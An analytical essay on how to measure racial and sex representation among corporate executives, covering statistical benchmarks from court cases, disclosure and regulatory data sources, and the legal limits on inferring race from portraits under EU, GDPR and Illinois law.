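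A later version, *Racial/ethnic misrepresentation of and bias against minority executives* (2024), deals with much of this problem by comparing executives with people who graduated from the same colleges in the same years. The gaps were −0.4 points for Asian executives, +0.1 for Black, −1.2 for Hispanic and +1.9 for White. The Hispanic shortfall barely changed from the earlier result for executives with American degrees. The Asian shortfall and the Black surplus almost disappeared, so those two findings had depended heavily on the list.

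A diversity score based on the graduate benchmark can be too lenient, which is the opposite of the 2017 race index's fault. Bermiss and colleagues suggest squaring each group's gap from the benchmark, adding up the squares and subtracting the total from 1. By their average benchmark for all executives, an entirely White team would score about 0.98 out of 1, because the other groups are so small in the graduate pool that leaving them all out hardly lowers the score. The same team would score 0 on the 2017 index and be classed as "biased".

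Promotion can also be biased even when a group's share of executive posts matches its share of qualified candidates. Suppose 4% of qualified graduates are Black, but a company recruits Black graduates energetically, and they make up 80 of its 1,000 hires. It later promotes 46 of the other 920 hires to executive posts, or 5%, but only two of the 80 Black hires, or 2.5%. Black people then hold two of the 48 executive posts, or about 4%, the same as their share of qualified graduates. An audit comparing those two shares would find no disparity, even though the company promoted Black employees at half the rate of everyone else.

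Despite the overall match, the Black share differs widely between senior posts. In Bermiss and colleagues' data, Black people held 42% of the 21 chief diversity posts, 11% of chief human resources posts and 8% of top legal posts, but only 1.3% of chief executive posts and 1.4% of chief finance posts. Among people who graduated in 1984 and were about 58 in 2020, the estimated Black share was 3.3%. At that share, 16 or 17 of the 501 chief executives would have been Black, but about seven were. In an earlier draft, Green and Hand also found that Black people were under-represented among S&P 500 chief executives relative to graduates.

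Bermiss and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the view that unfair hiring or promotion explains the large gaps relative to the US population. But they warn that the results don't imply that companies hire and develop talent without racial bias or discrimination. They leave that question to future research.

Hand later went further. Chicago Booth Review's *C-Suite Demographics Are Less Racially Biased than They Seem* (2024) quotes him as saying that the likely amount of discrimination "shrank down to almost zero", and reports his view that the findings can be read as showing a predominantly unbiased executive labour market. The earlier caution is more convincing, because the newer benchmark still only compares graduates with those who became executives, without following anyone through the decades in between.

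### How American courts choose the comparison pool

American courts have faced the same problem in discrimination cases. In the leading example, the Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the government accused a school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, does not require a workforce to mirror the general population.

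The trial court had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, of whom about 2% were Black. The Supreme Court rejected that benchmark and said the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. It explained that the general population can be a suitable benchmark for jobs that many people can do or quickly learn, such as truck driving, but may be of little use for jobs that need special qualifications. Running a large company needs such qualifications.

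The two sides still disagreed about which area the labour market covered. Black people made up 15.4% of teachers in the city and county of St. Louis together, but 5.7% in the county alone. The school district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black.

To see how much this mattered, the Court compared the difference between the expected and actual numbers with the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number would normally vary by chance. If an employer hires *n* people from a pool in which a group's share is *p*, and *x* of those hired belong to the group, then

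$$\text{standard deviations below expectation} = \frac{np - x}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

Over two school years the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom were Black.

| Labour market | Expected Black hires | Actual | Standard deviations below expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county (15.4%) | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| County alone (5.7%) | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

As a rule of thumb, the Court treated a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. The choice of labour market therefore determined whether the hiring figures looked like strong evidence of discrimination or could plausibly be due to chance. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to settle which market to use. Justice Stevens, who dissented, would have included the city because a third of the newly hired teachers lived there.

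The Court also considered when the teachers were hired. The district employed 1,231 teachers in 1973–74, and only 22 were Black, more than five standard deviations below the expected number even by the lower benchmark. But Title VII had applied to public employers only since March 1972, and the district had hired many of those teachers earlier. The Court said the district must have a chance to show that the shortage came from the older appointments. Counting faces on a leadership page has the same limitation as counting all 1,231 teachers instead of the 405 new ones, because it doesn't separate recent appointments from older ones.

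In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to salmon canneries in Alaska. Most workers on the canning lines were Filipino or Alaska Native, while most people in the better-paid jobs were White. The Court held that this difference was not enough to show discrimination, because the canning workers were not the pool of people qualified to be accountants, boat captains or engineers. By the same reasoning, a difference between a retailer's board and its shop staff would not be enough either.

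The Court also required workers to link a disparity to a specific employment practice. In response to criticism of the ruling, Congress restored some of the earlier protections in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, as EBSCO's *Wards Cove Packing Company v. Atonio* explains. Workers who base a claim on the effects of an employer's practices must still generally identify the practice responsible, unless they can show that the practices can't be separated for analysis.

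The Hazelwood test also shows that a count at one company can establish little. If a company chose 15 leaders at random from the US population, about two would be Black on average, and having none would be only 1.5 standard deviations below that. About one in eight such companies would have no Black leaders by chance. That would be about 21 of the 173 American companies in the 2017 study, compared with the 29 that Chekanov and colleagues listed.

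A team of 15 with no women is much more unusual. It is 3.6 standard deviations below the number of women expected if the comparison is a labour force that is 46% female, and 2.7 below if it is the 33% of business master's degrees that women received in 1986–87. An auditor would have good reason to question such a company, but the count couldn't show whether the company had rejected women, lost them or failed to attract them.

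Pooling companies gives the test more power. The S&P 500 had seven Black chief executives, about 2.5 standard deviations below the number expected from the graduate benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it would be if chief executive were the only post examined, because among many posts some gaps are bound to be large by chance. A pooled result also can't identify which companies, if any, were responsible.

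### Evidence about particular decisions

Records of who applied are usually better evidence of discrimination in hiring than any outside benchmark. In 1972–73 the Hazelwood district received 2,373 applications and hired 282 teachers, ten of whom were Black. The two sides disagreed about whether the records could show how many applicants were Black. If 100 were, the district hired 10% of them and 12% of everyone else, which looks nearly fair. If 300 were, it hired 3% of them and 13% of everyone else, which looks very unfair.

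In a separate opinion in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* that also covers *Hazelwood*, Justice Byron White (1977) expressed reservations about the Court's relative neglect of applicant data. But applicant data can also mislead. If a company is known for rejecting Black candidates, few may apply, and those who do may be unusually well qualified. The company could then hire Black applicants at the same rate as others while holding them to a higher standard.

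To study promotion and departure, researchers need to follow people after a company hires them. *Asymmetric Peer Effects at Work* (Linos, Mobasseri and Roussille, 2023) follows 9,037 new hires at a professional services firm and finds large racial gaps in promotion and turnover, even after controlling for observable characteristics. The study covers early careers, not senior posts, but following employees can reveal a loss of talent that comparing graduates with executives cannot. Such gaps still don't prove that managers treated people differently because of race, since the records may leave out relevant differences between employees.

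Researchers can study pay in much the same way, by comparing people with similar experience and duties. American courts don't require such an analysis to include every factor that might affect pay, but the choice of factors can change the result. If a company pays men and women with the same title equally but promotes women more slowly, an analysis that controls for job title will find no pay gap. Leaving out job title would reveal the gap but wouldn't show whether the promotion decisions were fair.

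Matched-application experiments provide the clearest causal evidence of discrimination. Kline, Rose and Walters randomly assigned names to fictitious applications, so qualifications could not systematically explain why employers contacted applicants with some names more often. But those applications were for entry-level jobs, and boards rarely choose a chief executive from unsolicited CVs. To test for discrimination in choosing a chief executive, an investigator would need to know whom the company and its search firm considered, whom they interviewed and why they rejected the others.

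## Other sources of data on executives, and legal limits on using faces

A company's hiring records often include candidates' own statements of their race and sex. Outside auditors without access to these records have to rely on what companies publish, what researchers can look up, or what they can infer from a name or picture.

| Source | What it measures | Whom it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
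| Company filings | Self-identified race and sex | Mostly directors | Companies and directors can decline |
| Reports to the US regulator | Mostly self-identified race and sex | US employees of larger companies | Confidential, with broad job categories |
| Search firms' research | Race or ethnicity pieced together from several sources | Often only the top one or two posts | Few people, and methods are hard to check |
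| People coding pictures | Perceived race and sex | Anyone with a portrait | Misses many Hispanic executives |
| Name-based prediction | How common a name is in each group | Anyone with a name | Misses most Black Americans |

### What directors say about themselves

Until December 2024, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange had to publish a table of their directors' self-identified gender, race and LGBTQ+ status. They also had to have a minimum number of directors from under-represented groups or explain why they didn't (Paul, Weiss, *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Nasdaq Board Diversity Disclosure Requirements*). The standard table gave only totals for the board, so it didn't link race to names, and it had a space for directors who preferred not to answer. It left out executives who weren't directors.

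On 11 December 2024 a federal appeals court struck the rule down by nine votes to eight. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the court found it inconsistent with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act but noted that companies could still disclose the figures voluntarily. The Conference Board's *At Big Companies, Board Diversity Disclosure Falls by Over 30%* (2025) reports that disclosure of directors' race and ethnicity fell by 32% in the S&P 500 between 2024 and 2025, and by 40% in the Russell 3000. It attributes the fall to the court's decision and to a wider retreat from public commitments on diversity.

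Before the ruling, 95.3% of S&P 500 companies had disclosed race figures for their boards, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Fifth Circuit Vacates Order Approving Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules*. If the two counts are comparable, about 65% still did so in 2025. These companies chose to disclose, so their boards may differ from the others. If Black directors held 14% of the seats at these companies and 8% at the rest, the filings would show 14%, although the true figure would be about 12%.

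Investors have also eased their pressure on companies over diversity. White & Case's *Nasdaq Board Diversity Disclosure Rules No Longer in Effect* recorded that, as of January 2025, the fund manager State Street would vote against the head of the pay committee at any S&P 500 company that withheld its workforce report. In February, Institutional Shareholder Services, the largest firm that advises investors how to vote, stopped considering directors' sex, race and ethnicity at American companies. Its rival Glass Lewis kept its policy in 2025 but began flagging the affected recommendations so that clients could vote differently.

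The old tables can still be used to test a classifier. An auditor could run it on a board's archived portraits from 2023 and compare the totals with what the directors reported that year, without asking any director about race again. The totals could match even if the classifier got some directors wrong, because errors can cancel out.

### Reports to the American regulator

The EEO-1, a form that American employers send to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), covers far more people. It typically includes more than 50 million employees at 73,000 employers, sorted into ten job categories (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The top category is "Executive/Senior Level Officials and Managers". The form excludes outside directors because they aren't employees.

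Self-identification is the preferred method on the form, but an employer may use its records or a visual judgement when an employee declines to answer, so some of the official figures measure perceived race. Morgan Lewis' *EEOC Proposes Rescinding Employer Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that the agency also changed the categories, adding a "Middle Eastern or North African" option in 2024 and withdrawing the option of reporting non-binary employees in 2025.

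A company can publish its own form, though the agency can't. Among the S&P 100, the largest American public companies, 60 published theirs in 2025, while 24 that had published the year before did not. Many companies complain that the ten categories don't fit their structure, but a shared form makes figures comparable between companies.

The July 2026 proposal to end the reports passed by two votes to one. It describes the data as unnecessary for enforcing the law and too burdensome to collect (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, also argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to improve their numbers. A group of former Democratic commissioners and legal counsellors replied that there was little evidence that companies routinely used the data this way. As an example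 of the data's value, the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, cited an investigation of a Californian supermarket chain accused of failing to hire non-Hispanic people. The reports had shown that its workforce was nearly 100% Hispanic.

Becker (2026), in *Does Your Employer Discriminate?*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed and that the EEOC could finish the rule by the end of the month. The filing website had not opened in May as expected, and according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), it was unclear whether the agency would collect the 2025 figures. As of July, the latest public figures were from 2023.

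Some state and city reporting rules would remain if the federal one ended. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* lists California, Minnesota, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York City among the places that require some kind of demographic report. But some Massachusetts employers comply by submitting a copy of the federal form, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Is This the End?* (2026), so the state would need a replacement.

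### Britain and the European Union

Self-reported data on leaders is shrinking in the United States but growing in Britain. In 2017 the Parker Review, a government-backed inquiry into the ethnic make-up of British boards, counted 85 directors from ethnic minorities among 1,050 at the 100 largest listed companies (the FTSE 100). It recommended that each company have at least one by 2021, and its 2025 report found that 95 did. Since 2022, Britain's financial regulator has also required listed companies to publish figures on the sex and ethnicity of their boards and senior managers, and to explain any missed targets.

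The European Union collects more data on sex. Its 2022 directive on women on boards set a target that, by 30 June 2026, the under-represented sex should hold at least 40% of non-executive seats, or 33% of all directors' seats, at large listed companies. Companies must report their figures every year, so an auditor who wants to count women on European boards has little reason to use a classifier. There is no equivalent for race, and in some countries the lack of data is deliberate. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not rest on ethnic origin or race.

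Photographs are therefore most tempting as a source of data on race, because companies in the United States are withdrawing their figures and much of Europe never had any.

### People who look at the pictures

Auditors can also judge portraits by eye. In 2018 Piranha Photography, a corporate photography agency, looked at the board photographs of the FTSE 100. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, 56% of the companies appeared to have no director from an ethnic minority, and another 33 had only one. Green Park, a recruitment consultancy, studied the same question and found that 58% had none.

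The two totals are reassuringly close, but they could refer to partly different companies. "Appeared" is also the right word, because a director with one Indian grandparent, or a Latin American director with a Spanish surname, may identify with a minority that nobody would notice from a photograph. Board Agenda nevertheless named five of the companies.

Search firms can identify executives' race or ethnicity more accurately because they use more than photographs. Bermiss and colleagues compared their coding of Asian, Black and Hispanic executives with that of the search firm Crist Kolder and found 12 errors among their own 80 executives and two among the firm's 82. They counted an error only where the two disagreed, so both error rates may be too low. The firm's list also covered only chief executives and finance chiefs, a small part of any leadership page.

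Commercial databases vary just as much in coverage. Bermiss and colleagues found a first degree for 80% of their S&P 500 executives in BoardEx, a database of directors and executives, but for only 28% in data from Revelio Labs, which gathers online profiles, CVs and job advertisements. Race is harder to find than a degree, which is fairly public, and an auditor who buys a vendor's race labels should ask whether the executives reported their own race or a researcher or program assigned it.

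### Names without faces

Predicting race from names doesn't require photographs, but the service that Bermiss and colleagues tried labelled only about 55 of 6,931 executives (0.8%) as Black. Their coder, who also saw pictures, labelled 246 (3.5%) as Black.

The same paper also gives a figure of 3.9%, which corrects the 3.5% for executives whom the coder missed. A footnote describes the 3.5% as already corrected, but the results table shows that it is not. The 3.9% is the better estimate of the share of executives who were Black, but the 3.5% is fairer for comparing the two methods because nobody corrected the name service's output either. By either figure, the name service found fewer than a quarter of the Black executives.

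The service's totals for Asian and Hispanic executives were close to those from the pictures and names, so an auditor could reasonably use names to check the counts for those two groups.

### A total or a label on a named person

All of these methods can produce either a total ("4% of executives in this industry are Black") or a label attached to a person ("Elena Ruiz: White"). Errors in a total may partly cancel out, but a wrong label on a named person affects that person directly. Ruiz might have to explain to colleagues why a public database lists her as White when she doesn't identify that way. A label based on an old portrait could also reveal that a director is transgender.

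Leaving out names doesn't always hide how an audit labelled each person, because companies publish names beside the portraits. If Ruiz is the only woman on a management team of ten and the audit reports the team as "10% female", anyone who opens the company's website can work out the sex it assigned to all ten people. If it reports "10% Hispanic", readers may wrongly guess which person it labelled Hispanic.

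The risk of mislabelling individuals is clearest when a company scores zero, because a list of companies with "no Black leaders" labels every leader at those companies as not Black. The 2017 study may have missed a Black director at MetLife. If so, its list mislabelled that director without printing a name. The risk is much lower for totals that cover an industry with hundreds of leaders.

### The European ban on inferring race

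The legal difficulty starts when the program labels each face, before anything is published. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use biometric data to categorise people individually and infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act counts facial images as biometric data. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act can also apply to an auditor outside the EU if the program's output is used in the EU.

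A race audit built like the 2017 study seems to fit that description, since the study's network classified each executive's race from a portrait. Publishing only totals would not obviously change this, because the program would still have classified each person individually.

Two exceptions might help an auditor. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of labelling training data so that it represents demographic groups equally. Checking a face dataset for balance fits this exception well. Auditing 7,207 portraits to judge the companies that employ the people in them is very different from the Commission's example, though an auditor could argue that the portraits are also a dataset. The Act also exempts systems that someone develops and puts into service solely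 for scientific research. A university study might qualify, but a commercial ranking for investors probably wouldn't.

Sex and age are not on the banned list. The Act treats biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes" as high-risk, which brings duties on documentation, data quality and human oversight. Whether this includes sex and age is arguable. EU law prohibits discrimination on both grounds, but the Act's preamble links the category to a list of sensitive data that contains neither. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so an auditor would need to check which date applies. A separate duty to tell people when a biometric categorisation system is being used on them was also originally due to start on 2 August 2026.

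The ban covers AI systems that use biometric data. It doesn't apply to a person who records race by looking at portraits, or to a program that uses only names, even though both methods can be less accurate than a good face classifier.

### Inferred ethnic origin as personal data

Data-protection law applies to all of these methods. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in similar form after leaving the EU, prohibits processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so the rules for processing them are looser.

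An inference from a portrait can count as sensitive data even if the portrait itself does not. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. Some declarations named a spouse or partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data, although nobody had stated an orientation. Predicting race from a photograph is a more direct inference than working out orientation from a partner's name.

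In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so an auditor can't avoid it by calling the labels unreliable guesses.

Explicit consent is the simplest exception, but asking 7,207 executives for consent would be almost as much work as asking them how they identify, which would give better data. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. This would be hard to apply to Ruiz, because her employer published her portrait and she may never have said anything public about her ethnicity. The most promising exception is the one for research and statistics, which depends on EU or national law and requires safeguards that would favour publishing totals and deleting individual labels. National exemptions for journalism and academic work also differ, so the same audit could be lawful in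 one member state and not in another.

### Illinois and scans of face geometry

The United States has no general federal law against inferring race from a photograph. Among state laws, companies worry most about the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private organisations to get written consent before collecting a "scan of hand or face geometry", and lets people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method. An organisation that scanned the faces of 200 executives in Illinois without written consent could owe $200,000 to $1 million.

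The Act excludes photographs, but several federal judges have held that it covers face scans made from photographs. Whether it applies therefore depends more on what the program computes along the way than on the label it outputs. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Meta because the numerical "face signatures" in that case could not identify anyone. A company whose classifier outputs only "female" and discards everything else could reasonably argue on that basis that the Act doesn't apply. The argument would be weaker for the race network in the 2017 study, because Sun and colleagues designed its 512 numbers to tell individuals apart.

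The law's reach also depends on where the conduct takes place. In 2019 IBM released *Diversity in Faces*, a collection of about a million Flickr pictures with facial measurements, intended to make face analysis fairer. Two Illinois residents whose pictures were in it sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading it. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for both companies because the relevant conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois, a defence that might not be available to an auditor working in Chicago.

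### Labels that the large vendors withdrew

Several large companies stopped selling some of these labels before the European ban. In February 2020 Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in its Cloud Vision service. It told developers that nobody can infer gender from appearance, and cited its principle of avoiding unfair bias. That June, IBM announced that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling.

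Microsoft followed in June 2022, withdrawing gender, age, emotion, smile, hair, facial hair and make-up labels from its Face service. The change applied at once to new customers and by 30 June 2023 to existing ones. Microsoft said such labels could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. The service continued to detect faces and report features such as head position and glasses. Two of the three sex classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested in *Gender Shades* are therefore no longer available.

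Amazon's Rekognition service still labels each face with a binary gender and an age range. In its documentation, Amazon warns that the gender label describes appearance, not identity, and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights. Rekognition does not label race, so an auditor's main options for race labels are free programs such as FairFace and DeepFace, or a general-purpose model that will provide them.
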